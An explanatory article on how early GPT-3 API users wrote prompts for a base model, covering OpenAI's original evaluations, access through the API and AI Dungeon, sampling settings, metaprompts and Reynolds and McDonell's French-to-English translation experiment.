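# Prompt programming by GPT-3 API users in 2020 and 2021

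## GPT-3, the tests in its paper and who could use it

Prompt programming is the practice of getting a language model to do a task by writing and revising the text it receives, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). The name comes from early users of GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020 and opened to selected outsiders in June. Some of these users were programmers, some were writers, and others reached a version of the model through a text game. Over the next year and a half, they found prompts that produced web page code, literary parody and better answers on tasks where GPT-3 had scored poorly in OpenAI's own tests. How much can be concluded from these results depends on what OpenAI had already measured and which model the users were actually using.

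### What a base model does

The first GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text and had not trained it further to follow instructions. A user supplies a prompt, and the text that the model adds is the completion. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, print an example in which the model corrects English. After earlier corrections in the same layout, the prompt ended like this:

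```
Poor English input: The patient was died.
Good English output:
```

GPT-3 completed the prompt with "The patient died." The labels and earlier corrections made a corrected sentence a very probable continuation, so GPT-3 could produce one without a component dedicated to grammar. Continuing a prompt with probable text can also give users something they don't want. When Brown and colleagues supplied the first sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and continued with replies.

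GPT-3 processes and generates text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. Its tokens come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary from character sequences that occur often in text, so a common word may be one token and a rare word several. A token covers about 0.7 words on average. GPT-3's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 English words, for prompt and completion together. Text outside the window has no effect on what the model generates next.

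At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. With a setting called temperature, T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. At T = 1 these are the probabilities that the model learned in training. As T approaches zero the top token takes nearly all the probability, and above 1 the unlikely tokens gain ground. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The same prompt can therefore yield a good completion on one run and a poor one on the next, which is why a single sample is thin evidence about the model in either direction.

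### How Brown and colleagues tested it

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, about 60 percent of them from a filtered crawl of the web, and trained seven smaller models for comparison, the smallest with 125 million weights. Brown and colleagues then tested the models on over two dozen existing datasets and on several tasks of their own. The datasets covered trivia, translation, reading comprehension, school science questions, pronoun puzzles and the logical relation between two sentences. Their own tasks included arithmetic and unscrambling words.

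They never adjusted the weights for a task. Everything the model received about the task was in the prompt, under three settings. A zero-shot prompt held an instruction and no solved example, a one-shot prompt held a single example, and a few-shot prompt held as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. For each test item the researchers drew the few-shot examples at random from the dataset's own training set and separated them with one or two line breaks. Where a dataset had a separate development set (a portion for tuning choices before the final test), they tried a few different numbers of examples on it and carried the best number over to the test. An appendix prints the wording for each task, in most cases a single format. This is one of the word puzzles:

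```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
skicts =
```

The expected completion is "sticks".

On multiple-choice tasks GPT-3 wrote nothing at all. One item, from a dataset on cause and effect called COPA, begins "My body cast a shadow over the grass because" and offers two endings, "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut". The researchers computed how probable the model made each ending after that beginning, and counted the more probable one as its answer. Since a long ending has more tokens to multiply together and so tends to come out less probable, they compared likelihood per token. For three datasets of exam-style questions they used a different correction, dividing

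P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:"),

which takes away the advantage of phrases that are likely in any context. They chose it because it raised scores on the development set.

For free-text answers, the researchers used beam search, which extends several partial answers side by side and keeps only the most probable ones, in this case four. Unlike sampling, it involves no random draw. They scored the results by exact match with a reference answer, by F1 (a measure of shared words) or, for translation, by BLEU (a measure of shared word sequences).

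Examples in the prompt made a large difference on some tasks and almost none on others. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 14.4 percent with no examples to 41.5 percent with 64. On the pronoun puzzles of the original Winograd set, it stayed between 88 and 90 percent with or without examples. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of the model's training data. If so, the score without examples understated what the model could retrieve.

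The zero-shot and few-shot prompts sometimes differed in more than the number of examples. For translation, the zero-shot prompt was a question asking for the translation, while the few-shot prompt was a column of sentence pairs joined by equals signs. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, only the few-shot prompts used a fill-in-the-blank layout. Few-shot accuracy was 86.4 percent with the blanks and 77.8 percent without them, so OpenAI's researchers already had evidence that changing the format could affect a score even with the same weights and dataset.

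OpenAI's researchers also searched the training data for the test questions, a check that people showing off good completions could rarely make. An earlier attempt to filter out such overlaps had partly failed because of a bug, and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers therefore flagged every test item that shared a run of words with the training text (usually 13 words, fewer for short items) and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. Most scores hardly changed. On PIQA, a dataset of everyday physical reasoning, the search flagged 29 percent of the items and accuracy fell by three percentage points without them, so the paper marks that result with an asterisk. It also marks the Winograd result with one.

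Brown and colleagues state in a footnote that terms such as "few-shot learning" are meant "to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns a task from the examples in a prompt or recognises one it met in training. In their discussion of the paper's limitations, they describe a range of possibilities that may differ by task. They argue that the ability to translate must come from training, because a page of sentence pairs is too little to learn French from. They think learning from the prompt is more likely for scrambled words and invented vocabulary.

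Their best evidence is a task in which GPT-3 had to recover a word after someone had put a stray space or punctuation mark between its letters. Accuracy was about 8 percent with no example, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with a hundred. Such strings are artificial and were probably rare in the training text, though the researchers could not confirm this. The prompt used the same instruction as above, "unscramble the letters", even though the letters were already in the right order. Some of the rise may therefore come from examples that made up for a misleading instruction. Examples did not help with words spelled backwards, which GPT-3 restored less than 1 percent of the time in all three settings.

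### What the paper left unscored

The paper reports no scores for three kinds of work that users soon took up. The clearest example is programming. Brown and colleagues list code completion as a possible application, but none of their tasks involves writing or completing a program.

The paper tested GPT-3 on fiction with StoryCloze, a dataset that asks a model to pick the right last sentence for a five-sentence story. GPT-3 chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time when given examples, but both endings were already written, so the test didn't measure how well it writes fiction. An appendix contains four poems that GPT-3 wrote from a prompt suggesting a poem in the style of Wallace Stevens. The researchers tried a few prompts first, then printed the next four samples without selection, and nobody graded them. The longest generated texts that were systematically judged were news articles of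 about 500 words, which readers tried to distinguish from articles written by people.

The paper also had no test in which GPT-3 kept up its side of a long conversation. Two of the reading datasets, CoQA and QuAC, consist of conversations about a passage. GPT-3 scored 85.0 F1 on CoQA, near the human level, and 44.3 on QuAC, far below the best systems. But in the prompt formats printed in the paper, the prompt already contains the passage and the earlier questions with their answers, and the model supplies one short reply. From reading GPT-3's output, the researchers reported that it sometimes lost coherence or contradicted itself over long passages.

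Stories and open conversation may be missing from the tests partly because every automatic measure in the paper needs a reference answer, and neither has one. This doesn't explain the absence of code, since a program can be run to see whether it works. Code may have been left out simply because the paper was about language tasks.

OpenAI also knew of some abilities that the paper did not measure, such as writing code. The original home page for its API included demonstrations titled "Code Completion" and "Natural Language Shell", the second of which turned requests in ordinary English into typed computer commands. When users got GPT-3 to write code in the summer of 2020, OpenAI had already demonstrated a version of this ability.

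### Access through the API

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to a model on the provider's computers and get text back. In its launch post of 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) described the service as "text in, text out" and told customers that they could "program" it by showing it a few examples. It also invited them to "help us explore the strengths and limits of this technology". The API offered the full GPT-3 under the name Davinci, alongside smaller models such as Curie and Babbage.

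The API launched in private beta. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that only qualified customers would get in and that companies including Reddit, Quizlet and Replika had tried the service before launch. The first two months were free, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). In July, when the first demonstrations of code were circulating, SiliconANGLE described access as by invitation only, with a long waiting list for the paid version. Academics had a separate programme, and in September OpenAI said that it had tens of thousands of applicants and had so far admitted a "very limited" number of researchers, with priority for work on fairness and representation. Anyone who wanted to release an application to the public had to pass a review, and OpenAI looked hardest at open-ended uses, where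 people could generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

The people who published prompts in 2020 were not a representative group, because OpenAI had selected them for access and they had then chosen to post their results. The number of users grew quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), a post from March, reports tens of thousands of developers and more than 300 applications.

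On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the API's waiting list for developers in supported countries. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) presented the change as a sign that the company now thought the model safe enough, and easy enough to monitor, for wider use. By then OpenAI had added to the API an "Instruct Series" of models that followed instructions better, and Codex, a separate model for turning English into code. So a prompt from late 2021 is evidence about the base model only if its author names the model that produced the completion.

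### AI Dungeon as a side door

People without an invitation could still use GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text game in which the player types any action and a language model continues the story. AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade* announced that paying players could use a version called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3. Players could also write their own opening, and some used this to ask the model questions unrelated to the game.

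Dragon differed from the model in the API because the company had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on text adventures. On 2 August 2020 the game's creator, Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), called the game "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general" and listed other differences. To stop people from using the game as a back door to the API, Walton used GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, to generate the first passage after a player's own opening. The game also blocked certain tokens, for quality or safety, and trimmed unfinished sentences from the end of the output. It passed the model only the last 1,000 tokens or so of the story, about half of what GPT-3 could accept.

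These differences could make AI Dungeon's output worse or better than the base model's. If a player asked a question in the custom opening and got nonsense, the nonsense may have come from GPT-2. If the model lost track of something from many turns earlier, the shortened context could explain it. A lively character or a well-sustained scene might owe something to the extra training on adventure stories, which the base model never had. Walton added that GPT-2 handled only a tiny share of requests and that "basically the entire game runs on GPT-3". That is true of ordinary play, but it doesn't rule out GPT-2 output for someone who tested only one custom prompt and the text that followed it. One reader replied to Walton that they were seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from the official API, and Walton agreed to put a notice in the game.

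## How users wrote prompts for a model that only continues text

A base model has no separate channel for instructions, so API users learned to choose a kind of document that would contain the output they wanted and write it up to the point where that output would begin.

Users shared most of what they learned through blogs and social media. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tried to turn this know-how into a general method. They drew on the work of Gwern Branwen, a writer who began experimenting with the API in June 2020, and described his demonstrations as the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's abilities. The advice is based mostly on practice. Reynolds and McDonell published scores for only one task, translation, and Branwen selected the completions he showed.

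### Telling the model which task is wanted

The most direct way to specify a task is to name it. The name can be a single word, such as "translate", or a description, such as "rephrase this paragraph so that a 2nd grader can understand it". In either case, the user doesn't explain how to do the task and relies on the model having learned it in training.

Some tasks have no name and would take a long time to describe. A user can demonstrate them with solved examples instead. Someone who wanted to put a list of people into a house style might write:

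```
Maria Lopez, born 1962 -> LOPEZ M. (62)
Peter Hahn, born 1975 -> HAHN P. (75)
Ruth Adler, born 1958 ->
```

Two examples establish the order, the capitals and the two-digit year. Reynolds and McDonell recommend demonstration for custom formats like this one. They also saw demonstrations fail. GPT-3 processes the whole prompt as one text, so it may treat the examples as parts of a continuing story and carry details from one example into the next answer. They suggest adding more examples, or context that makes clear the examples are independent.

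A user can also let a well-known person or situation stand for a set of instructions, which Reynolds and McDonell call a "memetic proxy". For example, the user can write a prompt that puts a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or the novelist Ayn Rand instead of listing the principles that should govern the answer. Their other example is a discussion in which the user wants thorough, simple explanations and wants to hear about any mistakes. They warn that stating these wishes as an instruction may produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker grows increasingly exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same wishes, and they expect it to stay on course for longer because the situation is familiar. They don't report a comparison of the two prompts. A proxy also brings in things the user didn't ask for, such as Gandhi's or Rand's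 biases.

Even a few words about a text's source can work as a proxy. In a blog post titled *GPT-3* (2020), the API user Arram Sabeti gave the model the same invented story title and author under four different opening lines. Sabeti expected "Here is an award winning short story:" to work best and a line attributing the story to fanfiction.net, a site for amateur fiction, to work worst. Sabeti printed the first five stories from each prompt and found that their quality followed the expected order. The fanfiction.net stories also had more spelling and grammar mistakes. Printing all five makes this better evidence than one chosen example would be, but Sabeti was the only judge and knew which prompt had produced each story.

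### Ruling out unwanted continuations

It is natural to think of a prompt as a message to one reader, who works out what the writer meant. Reynolds and McDonell argue that this is misleading, because GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways in which anybody might have continued the text. In symbols, the idea is roughly

P(completion | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) × P(completion | prompt, d),

where d runs over the kinds of document that the prompt could belong to. If a prompt would fit both a language exercise and a French novel, repeated runs will give some completions of each kind. The user's job is to add text that would be out of place in the novel.

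"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" gives the example of a prompt that begins "Translate French to English:" and continues on the same line with a French sentence starting "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi". The most common failure is that GPT-3 writes another French sentence. This is a reasonable continuation, since the heading introduces French text and nothing marks where that text ends.

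Starting a new line after the sentence suggests that the passage has ended, so English becomes more probable. But a passage can run over several lines, and the next line could still be French. Changing the heading to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps further, because a second French sentence would no longer fit the heading. Quotation marks show where the sentence begins and ends. They leave one gap, which is that a French passage may itself contain quoted speech, so more French could follow the closing mark. Labels deal with this:

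```
French: Mon corps est un transformateur de soi.
English:
```

In almost any document that labels one line "French:" and the next "English:", the text after the second label is in English. On one of the two models that Reynolds and McDonell tested, this format with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten. But the labels don't mark where the text should end, so after the translation the model may well begin another line with "French:".

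Solved examples constrain the model in a similar way. Text that starts with one sentence pair could still turn into something else, but after ten pairs, almost the only plausible continuation is an eleventh.

### Branwen's working rules

Branwen advised users to imagine that a person had already written the text they wanted, and to ask how its first few sentences would sound. His prompt for a summary begins "My second grader asked me what this passage means:" and then gives the passage, without asking for a summary. A parent's explanation to a child of seven or eight would come next, so the opening line conveys both the task and how simple the wording should be.

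If the model still didn't write what he wanted, he wrote the beginning of the answer himself. When he wanted literary parodies, GPT-3 kept switching to one-line reviews of famous novels or to fan fiction with self-indulgent prefaces. He then wrote the first two or three sentences of a sample parody, and GPT-3 finished it and produced dozens more, each with the passage it parodied.

Branwen also advised leaving out irrelevant detail. Writers usually mention things because they matter, even in fiction, so a stray fact in a prompt makes the completion more likely to build on it. He warned against typing errors too, because careless text tends to be followed by more careless text. He suggested imagining that the prompt had arrived by email from a stranger with no explanation. If it could be a joke or spam, GPT-3 has no extra information to rule that out. If a user asked how many eyes a horse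 has and GPT-3 started a knock-knock joke, Branwen would have the user rewrite the prompt before drawing any conclusion about the model's knowledge.

He traced most failures to four causes. The context window might be too short to hold the material the model needed. The prompt might not make the task clear. BPE might hide the letters or digits on which the answer depended, in which case changing the format could help. For example, he found that GPT-3 did better on anagrams with spaces between the letters, which made each letter a separate token. Finally, random sampling might pick a poor token even when the model assigned a better one a higher probability. For problems with several steps, he also recommended having the model write out the steps, for instance as a dialogue.

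This checklist is useful because each cause has its own remedy. But Branwen doesn't report how often each cause was responsible, and "the prompt was unclear" could explain any failure until somebody finds a prompt that works.

### Sampling settings and log probabilities

Some failures call for changing the settings rather than the wording. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If only the first token is correct, the chance of drawing a wrong one falls from 40 to 22 percent. Branwen therefore used low temperatures for questions with a right answer and high ones, up to about 1, for fiction. But low temperatures make repetition worse. At zero, the most probable token is always chosen, so once repeating the last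 sentence is the most probable continuation, the model will keep repeating it.

A second setting, top-p, removes improbable tokens altogether. The API selects tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least p, then samples only from those. With the three tokens above and a top-p of 0.85, the first two add up to 0.9, so the third is excluded. Branwen usually left top-p at about 0.95, which cuts off gibberish without much loss of variety, and suggested a value as low as 0.5 if improbable tokens seemed to be spoiling answers. He mostly avoided the API's penalties for repeated tokens because fiction and poetry need some repetition.

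Best-of sampling suits questions with a single right answer. If the wrong answers are scattered and each is improbable, the most probable of 20 completions has a good chance of being right, even at a high temperature. Branwen found that it could make poems worse, since the most probable poem is often repetitive or memorised. When he tried to get new versions of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", GPT-3 returned chunks of the original under every setting. His preferred compromise was to start at a high temperature without best-of sampling, then take the best of five once the poem had several distinct lines. He said he couldn't quite work out how best-of sampling affected quality.

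Log probabilities show users the probability the model assigned to each token. A token with probability 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.7, and one with probability 0.001 has about −6.9. Very low values in the prompt are a sign that its format is unusual. In a completion, they help users find where the text went wrong, and the log probabilities of alternative tokens show how close the model came to a different answer.

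Branwen used them on parity, the task of telling whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones. GPT-3 gave the two answers almost exactly equal probability, no matter how many examples he added. Sampled answers would have been right about half the time, which a user could have mistaken for partial success.

Users could also track the probability of a known correct answer as they changed parts of the prompt. This could reveal a rise from 1 to 5 percent, which would be hard to notice in a handful of samples. But a prompt adjusted this way is fitted to that question, so users would have to test it on new questions to see whether it works in general.

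### Prompts that led the model to write its own prompt

Writing a good prompt for every new task took time, so Reynolds and McDonell tried to have GPT-3 do part of the work. They used a metaprompt, which is fixed wording that a user adds to any question to get the model to write the specific guidance itself. A metaprompt can be very short, such as "This problem asks us to". If these words follow a question, the model will probably restate the task before answering, and the restatement then becomes part of the prompt for everything after it.

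Another metaprompt was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". Reynolds and McDonell added it to a question from the SAT, an American college entrance test, which asked for a pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan, and the example in their paper ends there. In a longer completion, GPT-3 followed the plan. It wrote that each pair consisted of two nouns, eliminated the right answer ("fledgling" and "experience") and chose "invalid" and "malady". Given f(x) = x·x and the same metaprompt, GPT-3 gave 27 for f(f(3)). The correct value is 81, but Reynolds and McDonell printed the answer without comment, and nobody pointed out the mistake for months.

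Reynolds and McDonell's most elaborate metaprompt is a short story with gaps for the model to fill. The narrator types a question into an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer it, dead or alive, real or fictional. The model fills the first gap with a description of the expert and the second with a name. The narrator then puts the question to the expert, and the model writes the reply. Reynolds and McDonell asked what humankind should do to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. GPT-3 described someone who had thought a lot about the problem and named Elon Musk. In the printed version, the narrator is surprised because he or she expected a philosopher or a computer scientist.

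The choice makes sense for a base model, because a name that often comes up in writing about a subject is a probable completion, whether or not that person knows the subject best. Results on other questions were mixed. When asked why the sky is blue, GPT-3 chose the astronomer Carl Sagan and gave a correct answer about the scattering of light. For f(f(3)), it chose the mathematician John von Neumann, but wrote that he stared silently at the narrator repeatedly, and he never answered.

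It is also hard to tell when the model has finished reasoning, because the length of the completion is unknown. To solve this, Reynolds and McDonell had GPT-3 compute the probability of the phrase "Thus, the correct answer is" after each token. When the probability peaked, they inserted the phrase and let the model complete it. They did not measure whether metaprompts raised accuracy over a set of questions, but they called for such tests.

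### Ambiguity, drift and changes of model

A prompt that looks clear to its writer can still fit several kinds of document. Sabeti needed 24 attempts to get 20 stories. The other four completions were text such as a summary or a copyright notice, which can also follow a title and an author's name. Branwen reported that a request to summarise the plot of *Harry Potter* in the style of Ernest Hemingway could produce a dozen profane reviews of twentieth-century literature, or a summary in Chinese.

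Long completions can also drift away from the task, because the model continues from its own output and one odd sentence makes further odd sentences more likely. Reynolds and McDonell tried to limit this drift by keeping the generated pieces short and putting fixed text between them, as in the Expert Generator. People who wrote long stories with GPT-3 chose between alternative completions and corrected them every few sentences, so the finished story depended partly on their judgement as well as on the prompt.

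Prompts also don't carry over reliably from one model to another. Branwen had steered GPT-2's topic by putting many keywords in the prompt, but with GPT-3 this seemed to help less or even hurt. AI Dungeon's version of GPT-3, which had extra training on adventure stories, often needed a descriptive warm-up before it stopped treating a question as part of a game.

### What still matters for models that follow instructions

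Companies now train their main models to follow instructions, so a user can usually just ask for a summary, but clear wording still matters. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, includes a test that resembles Branwen's email from a stranger. The user shows the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, and if the colleague can't follow it, Claude will probably have trouble too. Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for an instruction. For example, a user who wants no ellipses can explain that software will read the answer aloud.

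Solved examples remain useful, especially for controlling format and tone. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), eight models rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. On each task, prompts with examples gave the best or tied-for-best result for seven of the eight models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, examples cut the error on offensiveness from 28.9 to 5.3 percent. Examples can also limit a capable model. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), examples of how to use a software tool confine the newest models to a narrow range of approaches.

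The evidence on roles, the closest modern equivalent of the memetic proxy, is mixed. Anthropic says that even one sentence giving Claude a role makes a difference. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) found that calling the model an expert improved its reasoning, and that accuracy fell when "amateur" replaced "expert". The effect's size varied with the model and the test, and the paper leaves open whether roles help models that already reason at length before answering. In the rating experiment, giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a persona raised its error on offensiveness to 48.4 percent, well above its error with neither a persona nor examples.

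As recently as October 2025, Anthropic recommended writing the first words of the answer as a powerful technique, except when the model was using its extended reasoning mode. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's API rejects requests that end with a partly written answer. The company now tells developers to give a direct instruction or use a feature that forces the output into a set structure.

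Many users can also no longer change the sampling settings. Anthropic returns an error if a developer changes the default temperature or top-p on Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from requests whenever the model's reasoning is on. In that mode, developers therefore cannot use Branwen's method of checking how close a model came to giving another answer.

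Long lists of precautions can now be a burden. Anthropic removed more than 80 percent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming tool, and measured no loss on its own coding evaluations. It also advises developers moving to Claude Opus 5 to delete old reminders to check the work, because the model already does this and the reminders make it check too much. Both examples involve one company's models, and only the first was measured, on programming alone.

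An experiment in *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (2025) suggests one reason why such habits come and go. Polite prompts initially did not improve the reasoning of Qwen-2.5-7B-It, a small model. After the model was trained further on 2,500 examples with "Please" added to every instruction, adding "Please" to a prompt improved its performance.

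## French to English: when a prompt with no examples scored higher

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell measured the effect of some of this advice. They rewrote the prompt for French-to-English translation, a task on which GPT-3 had scored poorly without examples in OpenAI's tests, and ran it on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller models in the API. On Curie, a prompt with no solved examples scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten. They concluded that the examples in a prompt mainly indicate which already learned task the user wants, and that GPT-3 often doesn't learn the task from them. They called this hypothesis task location.

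### The prompts and the measure

The sentences came from WMT'14, a test set from a 2014 machine translation workshop that pairs French sentences with English reference translations. OpenAI's own prompts for this task came in two layouts. Without examples, the prompt was a question:

```
Q: What is the English translation of [French sentence] A:
```

With examples, it used equals signs:

```
[French sentence] = [English sentence]
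[French sentence] =
```

When OpenAI's published score rises between no examples and one, the cause could therefore be the example or the new layout.

Reynolds and McDonell ran both of OpenAI's layouts again through the API and added two prompts of their own. The "simple colon" prompt is the layout already shown, with a "French:" line and an "English:" line. For the versions with one and ten examples, they put solved pairs above it in the same layout. The "master translator" prompt has no examples and sets a small scene instead:

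```
A French phrase is provided: [French sentence]
The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:
```

They scored the completions with BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences. In its usual form,

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4),

where p1 is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p2 is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, with r the length of the reference and c that of the translation. Without the penalty, a model could score well by giving only the few words it was sure of.

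Suppose the reference is "The minister will visit the new school on Monday" and the model writes "this Monday" instead of "on Monday". Eight of the nine words match, as do six of the eight word pairs, five of the seven triples and four of the six four-word sequences. The BLEU score is about 75, although nothing is wrong with the translation. Decent translations can therefore score in the thirties. BLEU also pools its counts over the whole test set, so a middling score can mean that the model translated every sentence moderately well, or most of them well and some not at all.

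### What Babbage and Curie scored

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, run again | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, run again | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, run again | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's ten-example prompt by 5.4 points. On Babbage, it scored lower, 23.5 to 25.1. Reynolds and McDonell describe the colon prompt as better than the ten-example prompt and don't mention this exception. Their master translator prompt beat the ten-example prompt on both models, but only by 1.4 points on Babbage, and the paper gives no margins of error.

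The two prompts compared on Curie differ in layout as well as in the number of examples, none versus ten. With ten examples each, the colon layout beat OpenAI's layout on Curie by 5.5 points, so the labels account for nearly all of the advantage. On Babbage, the colon layout with ten examples scored one point lower.

Comparing prompts within the colon layout shows the effect of the examples more clearly, because nothing else changes. Going from no examples to ten added 0.6 points on Babbage and 0.1 on Curie. This is the experiment's best evidence that examples add little when the prompt is clear and the model can already do the task.

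The evidence is narrow because Reynolds and McDonell tested only one language pair in one direction, citing limited budget and time, and they didn't test Davinci, the full GPT-3. They also write that simple format changes improved most of the prompts without examples that had done worst in OpenAI's paper, particularly for question answering, but they give no scores for these.

### Which published scores to compare them with

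OpenAI hadn't announced how large Babbage and Curie were. Reynolds and McDonell inferred that Babbage was the model with 6.7 billion weights in OpenAI's paper and Curie the one with 13 billion, and they compared their results with the published scores for those sizes. This match was probably wrong. In 2021 EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, ran the API models on four datasets that OpenAI had used and compared their scores with the published ones. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a short passage, Babbage got 54.5 percent. The published figure is 54.7 for the model with 1.3 billion weights and 67.4 for the one with 6.7 billion. Curie got 68.5 percent, which is closer to the 6.7-billion model's 67.4 than to the 13-billion model's 70.9. The other datasets gave similar results. EleutherAI called the result suggestive but not ironclad.

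These are the published French-to-English scores from Brown and colleagues:

| Weights | No examples | 1 example | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 3.6 | 27.0 | 32.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 21.2 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 15.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |
| 13 billion | 22.4 | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| 175 billion | 21.9 | 35.6 | 41.4 |

Comparisons between two prompts on the same API model don't depend on its size, so the first table is unaffected. The comparison with OpenAI's published scores does change, mostly in favour of Reynolds and McDonell. If Curie had 6.7 billion weights, their colon prompt scored 33.3, more than double the published score of 15.5 without examples. It also beat the published score with one example, but fell 3.1 points short of the one with 64 examples, compared with 5.0 points under the original match. Under either match, OpenAI's 64-example score is higher than anything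 Reynolds and McDonell got from the corresponding API model. They couldn't run 64 examples themselves because of constraints in the API. They say in their abstract that prompts without examples can "significantly outperform few-shot prompts", which is true of some few-shot prompts but not of the best ones OpenAI had reported.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI's format scored lower in the rerun than in the original test. With one example, Curie scored 24.1, while the published score for a model of 6.7 billion weights is 31.6. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that OpenAI had changed the API or that they didn't know some of the original test's settings. Brown and colleagues had used beam search, for instance, and choosing tokens differently could lower a score. If the cause lowered every score in the first table equally, the comparison between prompts is still fair. But if it affected only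 the prompts with equals signs, the colon prompt may have had no real advantage, since the unexplained shortfall of 7.5 points is larger than its lead of 5.4.

With OpenAI's question and no examples, Babbage scored 15.9, far above the 3.6 that OpenAI published for a model with 1.3 billion weights and very close to the 15.5 for one with 6.7 billion. This is only weak evidence against EleutherAI's estimate of Babbage's size, because the scores for that question are erratic at every size.

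### Sentences that the model never translated

Without examples, the model with 2.7 billion weights scored nearly as high as the full GPT-3, which is about 65 times as large, and the 6.7-billion model scored lower than both. With one example, scores rose with almost every increase in model size. It would be strange if the largest model had learned hardly any more French than one so much smaller, so it is more likely that OpenAI's question often failed to produce a translation at all.

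Reynolds and McDonell read the completions and found that GPT-3 would add more French or print blanks and underscores, as if for a student to fill in. They called these catastrophic failures because the model had not attempted the task.

A rough calculation suggests that such failures alone could explain the difference if the model failed to attempt a little under two sentences in five. Suppose that the full GPT-3 translated 62 percent of the sentences as well as it did with one example, and that its other completions were of normal length but shared no words with the reference. Each of the four shares in the BLEU formula would fall to 62 percent of its value, and the score would fall from 35.6 to about 22, close to the published score of 21.9 without examples. Nobody reported the actual number of failures. Reynolds and McDonell didn't analyse how their scores were spread over sentences,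 but they recommended that test suites give results both with and without catastrophic failures. They predicted that the scores for no examples and for 64 would then be close, but didn't test this.

In the colon layout, adding one solved pair lowered the score by 5.5 points on Babbage and 5.7 on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell explained the drop differently, attributing it to GPT-3's tendency to treat examples as parts of one story. A minister from the solved pair, for instance, might appear in the translation of a sentence about football. Ten unrelated pairs make a continuous story implausible, which would explain why scores recovered with ten.

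In OpenAI's format, however, one example raised the score by 5.9 points on Babbage and 5.4 on Curie. Both results make sense if an example makes the task clearer but also adds content that can leak into the answer. OpenAI's question was unclear enough that the gain in clarity would outweigh the leakage, whereas the colon prompt was already clear, so an example would mostly add leakage. The change of layout may also have contributed to the gain in OpenAI's format.

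### Locating a task or learning it

The idea that examples help to locate a task predates the experiment. In May 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist discussed it in a post titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, with arithmetic as the example. OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in the prompt. A model that has learned addition has only to be shown that the user wants addition now, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth example could add to the first 49, except to rule out some perverse system that looks like addition 98 percent of the time. The post also pointed to OpenAI's chart for SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, where one example helped and further ones added rather little. The full GPT-3 averaged 58.2 without examples, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32.

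Translation suits this argument especially well, since even Brown and colleagues attribute the model's knowledge of French to its training. A single sentence pair raised the full GPT-3's BLEU score from 21.9 to 35.6. The further rise to 41.4 with 64 examples is harder to explain. The extra pairs might show the model the style of the reference translations, which BLEU rewards, or make it even less likely to do something other than translate.

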